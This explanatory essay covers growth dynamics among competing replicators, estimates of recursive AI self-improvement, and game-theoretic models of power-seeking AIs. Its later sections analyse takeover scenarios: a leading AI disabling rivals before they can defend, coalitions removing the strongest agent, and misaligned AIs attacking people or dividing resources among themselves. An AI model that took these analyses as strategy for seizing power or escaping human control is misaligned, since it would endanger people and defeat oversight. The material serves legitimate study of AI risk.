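Assadi observes that many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although it is generally safer and relaxing the restrictions would probably make their economies more competitive. People can therefore sustain an economically costly choice for decades, which supports Boudry and Friederich's view that regulation can shape a technology. But Assadi suspects that this freedom is temporary. Societies can afford such choices because their wealth is far above subsistence, and technology changes so quickly that selection has little time to eliminate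 those choices. If growth and innovation eventually stop, competition may again limit what societies can choose.

Competition could also change what the competitors value. Digital minds that people can copy and modify might evolve to enjoy work more or to care about little else. Even if their descendants later ended the competition and chose a future deliberately, they would choose it with values that competition had altered.

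Advanced AI might instead make it easier to keep values stable. Assadi considers systems that can do almost all human work better or more cheaply than people. They would not have to age or die, error correction could preserve their goals, and their owners could reset them if those goals drifted. If a group of humans chose the goals, Assadi would count the result as humanity choosing its future. But systems with fixed goals could lose ground to rivals that change theirs to compete better, so stable values would not be enough without at least one of his three conditions.

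## Growth rates and the survival of one or many

Whether an agent replaces rivals that grow a little more slowly, and whether an agent that starts ahead stays far ahead, both depend on how an agent's growth changes with its size.

Let x be an agent's size, which could mean its number of copies, its money or its computing power, and suppose it grows according to

dx/dt = k·xᵖ

The constant k sets the speed of growth, and the exponent p sets how growth depends on size. If an agent doubles in size, the amount it adds per unit of time is multiplied by 2ᵖ. With p = 1, agents of all sizes grow by the same percentage. Large agents grow by a smaller percentage than small ones if p is below 1, and by a larger percentage if p is above 1.

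The table follows two rivals with k = 1 that start at 110 and 100.

| p | Time | Leader | Rival | Leader's size ÷ rival's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100 | 3,659 | 3,600 | 1.02 |
| 1 | 5 | 16,325 | 14,841 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 0.009 | 11,000 | 1,000 | 11 |

With p = 0.5, the gap grows from 10 to 59, but the leader's advantage nearly disappears relative to their sizes. With p = 1, the ratio of their sizes stays at 1.10. With p = 2, the leader's size grows without limit as time approaches 1/110 (about 0.0091), when the rival is at 1,100. Nothing real can become infinite, so some limit that the equation leaves out must stop this growth first.

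In each case, the rival reaches every size a fixed time after the leader did. The delay is about 0.98 units of time with p = 0.5, 0.095 with p = 1 and 0.0009 with p = 2. A higher exponent therefore doesn't lengthen the delay, but it makes a delay of the same length a bigger advantage for the leader. With p = 2, the leader briefly has an overwhelming advantage, and then the rival grows just as suddenly unless the leader has stopped it.

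### When rivals share a limit

Now suppose the total size is fixed, so one agent can grow only if the other shrinks. An agent's share of the total rises if its percentage growth rate, k·xᵖ⁻¹, is higher than the other's.

- If p is below 1, an agent's percentage growth rate rises as it shrinks, so the two coexist even if one has a higher k.
- If p is 1, size makes no difference, and the agent with the higher k takes over from any starting share.
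- If p is above 1, size is an advantage. With equal k, whoever starts ahead wins. With p = 2, a newcomer with 1% of the total can displace the leader only if its k is more than 99 times as high.

These are the outcomes of the snowdrift game, the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt again, this time without any cooperation or defection.

The theory comes from research on the origin of life. In the 1970s, Manfred Eigen and Peter Schuster studied rings of molecules in which each helps to copy the next. Such a ring can grow with p = 2, so once one is established, even a better ring that appears later cannot replace it. In 1989, Gladkih and Szathmáry, one of the biologists who warned about evolvable AI, described the case of p below 1. *On the exclusion of exponential autocatalysts* (2023) summarises later work, which found that self-copying molecules with p = 1 exclude one another, while those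 with p below 1 coexist except in some limiting cases.

For p below 1, the two sizes settle at a ratio of (k₁/k₂) to the power of 1/(1 − p). If one type has a k that is 20% higher, the ratio is

| p | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster type ÷ slower type | 1.44 | 2.5 | 6.2 | 83 million |

At p = 0.99, a population of a million would contain less than one member of the slower type. In a finite system this means extinction, as Szathmáry points out in *A Radically New Way to Tune Compound Interest*, so an exponent just below 1 gives the slower type almost no protection.

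### Molecules that get in their own way

Günter von Kiedrowski made the first artificial self-copying molecule, a short strand of DNA, in 1986. Building blocks line up along an existing strand, which helps them join into a new one. But the new strand tends to stick to the old one, and neither can serve as a template until they separate.

*Adaptive Dynamics of Parabolic Replicators* (Meszéna and Szathmáry, 2001) explains why pairing between strands produces a growth exponent of 1/2. A pair forms when two free strands meet, so the number of pairs is proportional to the square of the number of free strands. When most strands are in pairs, the number of free strands is therefore proportional to the square root of the total. If the total quadruples, the number of free strands only doubles, and so does the production of new strands.

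The result is "survival of everybody" rather than survival of the fittest, but only under certain conditions. At low concentrations, strands seldom meet, so growth is close to exponential. The result also depends on which strands decay. If only free strands decay, pairing protects strands as well as delaying their copying, and the fastest copier excludes the rest. If pairs decay as fast as free strands, and half of all strands are in pairs, a newcomer can invade if it copies itself more than half as fast as the resident. Evolution then favours faster and faster copiers, each coexisting with slower ones that survive because they are rare.

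Coexistence also depends on which strands stick together. If strands pair only with their own type, the growth rate per strand is proportional to k/√(number of own type), which gives rare types an advantage. If they pair equally readily with any type, it is proportional to k/√(total number), so all types slow equally and the type with the highest k takes over. An exponent below 1 therefore preserves diversity only if each type's growth slows with its own numbers rather than with the total.

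### Competitive exclusion

Two types that depend on the same single resource usually cannot both last, which ecologists call competitive exclusion. Suppose members of both types die at a rate of 0.1 and copy themselves at a rate of k times the resource level. A type with k = 1 keeps growing until the resource falls to 0.1, but a type with k = 0.8 starts shrinking once the resource falls below 0.125, so the second type dies out.

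For both to survive, each type must limit itself more than it limits the other. In the standard Lotka–Volterra equations, the growth rate per member of type 1 is

r₁[1 − (N₁ + αN₂)/K₁]

Here N₁ and N₂ are the numbers of each type, r₁ is type 1's growth rate when both are rare, and K₁ is the number at which type 1 stops growing when alone. α is the effect of one more member of type 2 on type 1's growth, relative to the effect of one more member of type 1. Type 1 can invade an established population of type 2 if αK₂ is less than K₁, and the same rule applies with the types swapped.

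If both types have a K of 1,000 and α is 0.5 in both directions, each settles at 667. If α is 1.5, whichever type is common keeps the other out, so the one that starts with more members wins. Type 2 can survive with a K of only 800 if α is 0.5, and type 1 then settles at 800 and type 2 at 400. But if α rises to 0.9, the 1,000 established members of type 1 have the same effect on type 2 as 900 of its own members, which is more than type 2 can sustain, and it dies out. The more two types compete for the same things, the smaller the disadvantage either can survive.

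### Bacteria and yeast over thousands of generations

In 1988, Richard Lenski founded twelve populations of *E. coli* that live on a small daily supply of glucose. In one population, two types had emerged by generation 6,000 and continued to coexist, although a single type might be expected to win when there is one main food. One type grows about 20% faster in fresh medium, the other does better on substances the first releases, and each increases when it is rare.

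In 2017, Benjamin Good and colleagues published an analysis of DNA from 60,000 generations of the experiment. In at least nine of the twelve populations, two lineages had coexisted for more than 10,000 generations. Competitive exclusion continued within each lineage, as fitter mutants kept displacing their relatives, but neither lineage eliminated the other.

Long coexistence can still end. In one of the populations, some bacteria evolved the ability to feed on citrate, which had been in the medium from the start. Their relatives without this ability survived alongside them for more than 10,000 generations and then died out. But when Lenski's group restarted the population from samples frozen before the extinction, these relatives survived for 500 generations in every rerun, so their extinction was probably not inevitable.

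Rozenn Pineau and colleagues reported a similar split in 2024 in the long-term experiment with snowflake yeast. Over 715 daily rounds, one kind of cluster gave rise to a small-cluster and a large-cluster lineage, which coexisted for about 4,300 generations. Small clusters compete better for oxygen and grow faster, while large ones sink faster and are more likely to reach the next round, so both could succeed even though every cluster faced the same selection.

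### Returns to AI self-improvement

AI companies increasingly use AI systems to do the research that improves AI systems. If an AI system took over this work completely, many people would call the process recursive self-improvement. A company with a better system could then improve it faster. Its lead would widen if the exponent p were above 1 and shrink if p were below 1.

One argument for a p below 1 is that training has steeply diminishing returns. Each equal reduction in a language model's error requires multiplying computing power, rather than adding a fixed amount. AI also progressed at a fairly steady rate for years while the number of researchers and chips grew exponentially, so research seems to have become harder as it advanced.

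Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, turn this question into a formula. Let A be algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when training a model of given ability takes half as much computing power. The role of p falls to the percentage by which the rate of improvement in A rises when A is 1% higher and human labour and computing power stay the same. It has two parts:

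p = direct effect of A + (effect of AI ability on research × effect of A on AI ability)

The direct effect is low if good ideas become harder to find. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, this part alone is well below 1. AI differs because the second part adds a loop, in which better algorithms produce more capable AI, which finds better algorithms.

Cunningham and colleagues made a rough calculation of whether p exceeds 1, measuring ability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results. Three quantities decide the answer:

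1. Efficiency has roughly tripled each year, and so has research effort, so the return to research is about 1.
2. Doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points of ability, or 6.5 points for each unit of its natural logarithm.
3. The loop therefore accelerates by itself if each point of ability raises research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, when AI tools had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and in 2026 Anthropic's staff estimated that AI made them four times as productive. That is a gain of about 9% per point, so the strength of the loop is roughly 0.09 × 6.5, or about 0.6, and p is below 1.

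This conclusion depends heavily on the first quantity. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that efficiency grows tenfold a year rather than threefold. If only that number changes, the return to research is 2.1 and the loop's strength is about 1.2, so p is above 1. Correcting other errors would probably lower p. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, and the return to research is lower if research effort has grown faster than they assume.

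### Faster progress at Anthropic

More recent evidence concerns the speed of progress at Anthropic. *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, by Rodriguez, explains that the company's threshold for dramatic acceleration is AI speeding up research enough to fit two years of progress into one. In July 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5 did not cross this threshold. In its September system card for Opus 5.5, it estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, according to thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

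METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) in November, after examining Anthropic's internal data for 11 weeks. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives the main result, which is that scores on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR called it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

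*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and that it falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

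Even a true doubling of the growth rate would not show that p is above 1. The percentage growth rate is k·xᵖ⁻¹, so it can double because p is above 1 and x has grown, or because k has risen. If efficiency grew ninefold while its growth rate doubled, and every other input stayed constant, p would be about 1.3. But companies also add staff and chips, and AI assistance needs computing power. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing power devoted to running coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. Adding inputs like these raises k, which can double the pace of progress once without making it accelerate further.

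In informal estimates collected by METR, employees who used Anthropic's best internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive. That was twice the gain they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. If the newer model is no more than four or five points better, a doubling would be enough to reach the 15% threshold. But people are poor judges of their own productivity, and a task that takes a twelfth of the time may be only a small part of a research project.

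In *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, Linch (2026) argues that the doubling understates AI's effect on research work, because research has diminishing returns and doubling the pace of progress requires more than double the work. If so, AI ability raises research effort more than the pace of progress suggests, but research effort also produces less progress, and p depends on both effects.

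### Why nobody has measured the exponent

To measure p, researchers would have to see how much a better AI system speeds up the next improvement while staff, data and computing power stay the same. In practice, all of these grow together. Cunningham and colleagues found almost no data on what companies spend on running AI for research, and only uncertain estimates of the computing power used to train models since 2024.

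Companies also have reasons to keep such data private. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that AI was speeding up the company's research, though it was hard to say exactly how much. He said that publishing what drives the speed-up could help others go faster.

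The available data mostly do not measure p. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October, its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that take a person two to four hours. The median researcher said they would give up 30% of the team's computing power to keep their coding agents for three months. That indicates how much the agents are worth, but p depends on how much more a slightly better agent would be worth.

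The exponent can also change. Suppose training consists of two processes that each use half the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process 10 times as efficient makes training 1.8 times as efficient, but making it 100 times as efficient makes training only 1.98 times as efficient. Progress could accelerate for a while and then stall until AI could improve the other process too. Cunningham and colleagues' calculation also leaves out revenue, which could have the opposite effect by paying for more chips and data.

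### From a growing industry to a growing lead

An industry can accelerate while the gap between its leading companies shrinks. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, asks whether a small improvement leads to a larger or smaller one in the next round of development. The answer is the ratio

(gain in research productivity × share of the gain that reaches the next system) ÷ increase in difficulty

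Suppose an improvement raises research productivity by 10%, 60% of this gain survives testing and reaches the next system, and further progress becomes 8% harder. The ratio of the gain passed on to the added difficulty is 6/8, or 0.75, so the effect fades. If 90% of the gain reached the next system, the ratio would be 9/8, or 1.125, and the effect would grow. A ratio above 1 corresponds to a p above 1.

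With several companies, it matters who benefits from an improvement. Two companies might be at the same level until one finds an extra improvement worth 1 unit. In the next round, this leads to a further 0.8 units at that company and 0.3 at the other, through publications, hiring and copying. The total is 1.1, but the gap is only 0.5. After another round, the total is 1.21 and the gap is 0.25. Progress accelerates, although neither company could sustain the acceleration alone, and the lead disappears. If neither company had benefited from the other's improvements, and each unit had led to 1.1 more at the same company, the gap would have grown to 1.21.

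A company could therefore pull away through self-improvement alone only if p stayed above 1 for several rounds, counting only the improvements it keeps to itself. If the ratio is 1.5 and an improvement takes six months to affect research, Burtsev's formula implies that an advantage takes at least ten months to double, however much research the company does. When he varies only the strength of the feedback in his scenarios, the time from AI that matches people to AI far beyond them ranges from 53 years to less than six months, and no data yet narrow this range.

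A p below 1 would not guarantee that many companies survive either. If the leader's discoveries use up the easy ideas for everyone, small companies gain no advantage from being small, just as rare molecules gain none from being rare when strands stick to any type. A company with a lasting edge can then still take over a shared market. Small companies are safer if they can follow their own lines of research or serve customers the leader neglects, much as some *E. coli* live on another lineage's waste. A company that outgrows each of its rivals may also still be weaker than all of them combined.

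## Attack, defence and coalitions among powerful agents

An agent that is ahead of its rivals could use its lead to disable them while they are still weak, instead of outgrowing them. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein modelled this possibility in a 2023 draft. They assume that somebody builds at least one AI that plans strategically and seeks power, and ask whether a single AI will end up in control (a unipolar outcome) or several will survive (a multipolar outcome).

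### The race between attack and defence

The basic model has a leader, a laggard and four lengths of time:

- Takeoff time runs from an AI's creation until it acts on its own and can plan an attack or a defence.
- The lag is how much later the laggard's takeoff begins.
- Attack time is how long the leader needs, after its takeoff, to prepare and carry out an attack.
- Defence time is how long the laggard needs, after its own takeoff, to protect itself.

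An attack permanently disables a rival that has no defence in place and fails against a rival that has one. Counting from the start of the leader's takeoff, the leader can strike after its takeoff time plus its attack time. The laggard is safe after the lag, its takeoff time and its defence time. The leader therefore prevails if

attack time < lag + defence time

Takeoff time drops out of the comparison because both agents need the same amount of it. Suppose the laggard is 15 days behind, an attack takes 30 days and a defence takes 3. If takeoff lasts 100 days, the laggard is safe on day 118, 12 days before the attack comes on day 130. If takeoff lasts 1,000 days, both events happen 900 days later and the laggard still has 12 days to spare.

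Bostrom argued in 2014 that the course of a takeoff matters. In his example, an AI needs nine months to reach a crossover point, after which it drives most of its own improvement, and three more months to become far more capable than people. A leader with a six-month head start finishes three months before its rival reaches the crossover. In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model this makes no difference, because a finished defence works however strong the attacker is. They acknowledge that the course of takeoff would matter if success depended on relative strength, and the rate of return to self-improvement would then matter too. Takeoff time also matters if one agent needs longer than the other, for instance because safety measures slow it down.

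### Two worked examples

Most people could not put exact numbers on these times, but they may have an opinion about which is longest. Suppose someone expects the lag to last months, an attack to take days, and a defence to take about half as long as an attack. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein turn these expectations into the following probabilities.

| Longest | Middle | Shortest | Probability | Does the leader prevail? |
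|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lag | Attack | Defence | 0.70 | Yes |
| Lag | Defence | Attack | 0.20 | Yes |
| Defence | Attack | Lag | 0.01 | Yes |
| Defence | Lag | Attack | 0.01 | Yes |
| Attack | Lag | Defence | 0.04 | Depends on the lengths |
| Attack | Defence | Lag | 0.04 | Depends on the lengths |

The leader prevails whenever the lag or the defence alone takes longer than the attack, so the probability of a unipolar outcome is at least 0.92. It could be higher because the leader also prevails when the lag and the defence are each shorter than the attack but together take longer. For example, a lag of 6 days and a defence of 5 days together outlast a 10-day attack.

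In the second example, the lag averages 15 days, the attack 30 and the defence 3, with standard deviations of 3, 3 and 1. On average, the laggard is ready 12 days before the attack. The standard deviation of this margin is √(9 + 9 + 1), or about 4.4 days, so the leader strikes in time only if the margin falls more than 2.75 standard deviations below its average. If the times are normally distributed, the probability of this is about 0.003.

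The result depends on the assumed uncertainty and average lag. If all three standard deviations were three times as large, the leader's chance would be about 18%. If the average lag were 27 days instead of 15, the chance would be 50%.

Nobody has measured these times, so the examples only show what follows from their assumptions. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively expect both the lag and the defence to take longer than an attack, partly because of research on computer security. Suppose a system has 100 hidden weaknesses, and the attacker and the defender each find one at random. The chance that the defender has repaired the one the attacker found is 1%. But if both can find all 100, the defender can repair every one. More investment by both sides can therefore shift the advantage from attack to defence.

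### Why a benchmark lead is not the lag

Rankings of AI models show how many months one company's test scores trail another's, which is different from the lag in the theoretical model. Companies use their best models internally before releasing them, so the gap between releases can be longer or shorter than the gap between the systems themselves. Test scores are also a poor guide to when a system could start to act on its own and plan against rivals. Two AI models with the same score might both be far from takeoff, or only one might be near it.

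The outcome depends on how long attack and defence take, as well as on the length of the lag. A three-month lag is decisive if an attack takes a week, but hardly matters if an attack takes two years and a defence takes a month. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect the lag to shrink as more developers enter the race and fill the gaps between one level of ability and the next, and to grow if abilities arrive in unpredictable jumps.

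### Whether the leader would attack

So far the leader attacks automatically. A more realistic leader compares what it could gain with what it could lose. Let V be the value it places on a successful attack, N the value of not attacking and F the value of a failed attack. If p is the probability of success, attacking is the better choice when

p > (N − F)/(V − F)

Suppose the leader values success at 100 (V), not attacking at 50 (N) and failure at 40 (F). Failure is then only slightly worse than not attacking, so the leader attacks if its chance of success is above 17%. If retaliation would lower F to −100, the threshold rises to 75%. But a leader that is 92% sure of success would still attack unless F were below −525.

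Defending is usually worthwhile, because a small chance of preventing destruction can justify the resources a defence requires. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein therefore predict that leaders will almost always attack and laggards will almost always defend, unless a failed attack carries a heavy penalty, such as retaliation or the loss of trade with the surviving rival.

This prediction assumes that sole control is worth far more to the leader than peace. If N were 90 instead of 50, the first threshold would rise from 17% to 83%. A leader might value peace that highly if trade gave it most of what it wanted, or if its goals were easy to satisfy. One of the paper's proposals is to build AI systems whose goals have an upper limit, so that controlling everything would bring them little more than controlling a part.

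The laggard could also attack, but because it starts later, its attack succeeds only if the lag plus its attack time is shorter than the leader's defence time. While it prepares an attack, it has no defence, so a leader that strikes first will destroy it.

### Uncertainty and larger numbers

An AI may not know whether it is ahead of or behind its rivals. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue that this uncertainty favours defence, since an agent that might be behind is less likely to win by attacking and more likely to be attacked.

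Suppose two agents know that one of them started six months before the other, but not which one. An attack takes 12 months and a defence takes three. An agent that defends is safe even if it started second, because its defence is ready nine months after the first agent started, when an attack would still be three months away. Defending is therefore much safer than attacking, since an agent that attacks loses everything if it started second and the other attacks too.

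The argument fails if an attack takes only five months, because the laggard then cannot protect itself in time. An agent that expects the other to attack loses if it is behind, whatever it does, so its choice matters only if it is ahead, in which case attacking wins. Uncertainty about who leads can therefore prevent an attack mainly where the laggard would have time to defend itself anyway.

Political scientists often expect better information to prevent wars, because two sides that agree on who would win can settle without fighting. In the model, uncertainty instead makes fighting less likely, because the agents are assumed to be unable to make deals.

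More rivals also make sole control harder. If the leader has a 92% chance against each of ten rivals and the results are independent, its chance of defeating all ten is 43%. The leader also has to divide its resources among the attacks. However, if all ten rivals share the same weakness, one method may work against all of them, which would keep the chance close to 92%. Variety among AI systems therefore offers some protection, though Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein note that it could also make it harder to align them all (make their goals match those of the people they are meant to serve) with one method.

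Having more agents may reduce the chance of a single winner without reducing conflict. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), language-model agents played games in which they could attack one another. War was more common with more than two agents, and 51 of the 65 wars in these larger groups had several attackers in the same period. Communication made war less common. When agents knew that a game would last exactly ten periods, every game ended in war, much as cooperation breaks down in a prisoner's dilemma with a known last round. No agent actually ceases to exist when it is attacked in these games, so the frequency of war in them is weak evidence of how often powerful systems would fight.

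### Coalitions that hold together

The strongest agent may be able to defeat any single rival but not all of them together. Suppose four agents have powers of 3, 4, 5 and 10, and a group can remove the others if it has more than half the total power. The three weaker agents have 12 of the 22 units between them, which is enough to remove the strongest. If they do nothing, the strongest might remove them one at a time, so each has a reason to join the others against it. Players of multiplayer strategy games often combine against whoever is ahead for the same reason.

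This argument leaves open what happens after the coalition wins. Its members could turn on one another, and an agent that expected to be next would not join in the first place. The economists Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin analysed this problem in 2008. They assumed that no promise is binding and that agents look ahead. The solution comes from working backwards:

1. In a pair with unequal powers, the stronger agent has more than half the power and removes the weaker.
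2. Among agents with powers of 3, 4 and 5, any two could remove the third. But the weaker of those two would then be removed by the stronger, so it refuses to take part. The three therefore stay together.
3. The agent with 10 cannot find allies. It would be stronger than any one or two of the others combined, so it would remove its allies after the victory.
4. The agents with 3, 4 and 5 can therefore safely combine to remove the agent with 10.

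In this model, being the strongest is dangerous for an agent with less than half the total power. If the strongest agent had 13 units instead of 10, it would have more power than the other three combined and could remove them all.

Three agents stay together here because removing one would expose another to removal. The same reasoning shows that such a balance can be fragile. If powers are nearly but not exactly equal, a group of seven is stable, because no majority within it could remain together after removing the rest. If one of the seven disappears, the strongest three of the remaining six have a majority and form a stable group, so they can remove the other three.

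Everybody can survive under some distributions of power. With powers of 5, 3 and 2, neither the strongest agent nor the other two together have more than half. The strongest could remove one of the others with the third's help, but it would then remove the helper too. Game theorists worked out conditions of this kind, and *Balance of Power and System Stability* (Van Belle, 1998) later examined them using a seven-player simulation of international politics. That study counts a system as stable only if all participants survive. By this standard, the example with powers of 3, 4, 5 and 10 is unstable, although it ends with three independent agents rather than one.

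### When power changes

The calculation above keeps each agent's power fixed. If the three winners also divide the defeated agent's 10 units, they remain safe from one another as long as none of them ends up with more than half the total. The agent with 5 would need more than 6 of the 10 units to exceed half.

Unequal growth poses a greater problem. Suppose the agent with 5 grows by 10% per round and the other two by 5%. After eight rounds, it is stronger than both together and can remove them. The other two could have removed it earlier, but the agent with 4 would then have removed the agent with 3, so the weakest agent has no reason to help, even though waiting will not save it either. A coalition that is stable today can fail to stop one of its members from taking over later.

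A coalition also needs time to form. If the leader can strike before the others have any defence, their combined power does not help them. The balancing argument is therefore strongest when attacks are slow, rivals can detect the preparations and no agent already has most of the power.

### Simulations of competing states

Political scientists have used simulated states to study whether conquest ends with one power. In Lars-Erik Cederman's 1994 model, the number of great powers results from the contest rather than being fixed in advance.

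*Agent Models of Political Interactions* (2008) quotes the claim that simulations in which one state's gain is another's loss tend "to produce universal empires". It mentions Rome, China and the Incas as historical parallels. But none of these empires ruled the whole world, and the paper notes that such simulations focus on military force and neglect economic power. States that can gain from trade have less reason to conquer.

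The result also depends on the rules of conquest. *A model for the emergence of geopolitical division* (2010) started with 400 equal states on a square grid. When chance alone decided the contest, one state eventually held all the territory. When differences in the states' shapes also affected it, several states survived. Their number stayed constant for at least 50,000 steps, ten times as long as it had taken to settle.

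A single state can take all the land by luck alone, just as a single lineage can take over a finite population. If land changes hands at random and defeated states never return, a world with one state is the only situation that cannot change, though it would not be permanent if large states could break up. One state taking all the land in a simulation is therefore weak evidence that the strongest state has a lasting advantage.

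### Which outcome is safer for people

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively consider a multipolar outcome safer. They imagine that each new AI has a 10% chance of being aligned with humanity. If one AI takes control, people have a 10% chance of a good outcome. If many survive, about a tenth of them will be aligned, and people may also gain influence by joining coalitions, as small states do.

How much this helps depends on how many aligned AIs people need. With ten AIs and independent chances, the probabilities are as follows.

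| Aligned AIs needed, out of ten | Chance of having enough |
|---|---|
| At least one | 65% |
| At least two | 26% |
| At least three | 7% |

People are better off with ten AIs if two allies are enough, but not if they need three. The AIs' chances of being aligned may also not be independent, because developers use similar methods and one mistake could misalign all ten. The chance that any are aligned would then be close to 10% again.

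Having many AIs also exposes people to conflicts among them. Suppose one ally is enough for a good outcome, but each year brings a 1% risk of a war among AIs that nobody survives. The 65% chance of a good outcome then falls below 10% after 187 years. A single aligned AI could prevent such wars, and its 10% chance of being aligned would not decline with time if its goals stayed fixed. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that frequent conflict could make relying on a single AI the safer choice.

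Competition is a further problem for the multipolar side, since AIs that spend resources on people may grow more slowly than AIs that do not. But a world with several AIs gives people more chances to learn from mistakes. If an early system turns out badly and the others can contain it, developers can build the next one differently, whereas they would not get a second attempt if one misaligned AI had sole control.

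Carlsmith argues in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) that the number of powerful AIs does not settle how dangerous they are. Many misaligned systems could compete and cooperate with one another while people lost all influence, which could be as bad for people as rule by a single AI. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) considers whether people could keep their influence by playing AIs against each other. But a misaligned AI might attack people first to gain an advantage over a rival AI. Even two aligned AIs could fight if their goals differed slightly or they needed the same resources.

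Better computer defences make it harder for a misaligned AI to disable its rivals or overpower people, but they also protect misaligned AIs from an aligned leader. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein still favour automatic detection and repair of weaknesses, because it helps people defend themselves whether one AI survives or many do. They are less sure about encouraging more developers to build powerful AI. This would shorten lags, but it would also make it harder for humanity to decide against building such systems or to shut down dangerous ones.

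### A binding division of resources

Powerful agents could also divide resources instead of fighting over them. Suppose two AIs dispute 100 units, the leader has a 70% chance of winning them in a war, and each side would lose 10 units by fighting. On average, war leaves the leader with 60 units and the laggard with 20. Any division that gives the leader between 60 and 80 units, and the laggard the rest, is better for both.

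The political scientist James Fearon explained in 1995 why two sides may fight even when such a deal exists. They may have private information about their strength and a reason to exaggerate it, or they may be unable to trust each other to keep the agreement. Suppose the leader's chance of winning will soon rise to 90%. A war would then be worth 80 units to the leader and nothing to the laggard, so the leader could demand a new division that left the laggard almost nothing. Expecting this, the laggard may prefer to fight now. Anything it gives up to keep the peace would also strengthen the leader for a later attack.

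Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think both problems would affect AIs in a contest for control. Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, argues that these problems are especially likely between AIs and people. People find it hard to measure what an AI can do or understand how it works, and the two sides may draw different conclusions from the same evidence.

Advanced AI might also make promises easier to enforce. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that it could help monitor arms-control agreements and let countries make binding commitments. Two AIs might read each other's code, use joint inspectors or build a third system to enforce their agreement. Each would have to be sure that this system followed the agreed terms and that neither AI could later outgrow or alter it. But an agent could also bind itself to carry out a threat unless others gave in.

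If all powerful agents accepted an agreement that none could break, they would keep separate goals and resources, but a shared authority would have the final say on the use of force. This arrangement could be a singleton in Bostrom's sense, provided the authority could also suppress new threats.

Such an agreement could end the fighting without protecting people. The division would probably reflect the signatories' power, and people would have little to bargain with if AIs already controlled the weapons, factories and computers. An aligned AI with 10% of the power could bargain for a share on humanity's behalf. Without such an ally, people would need to secure enforceable rights while the AIs still depended on them.
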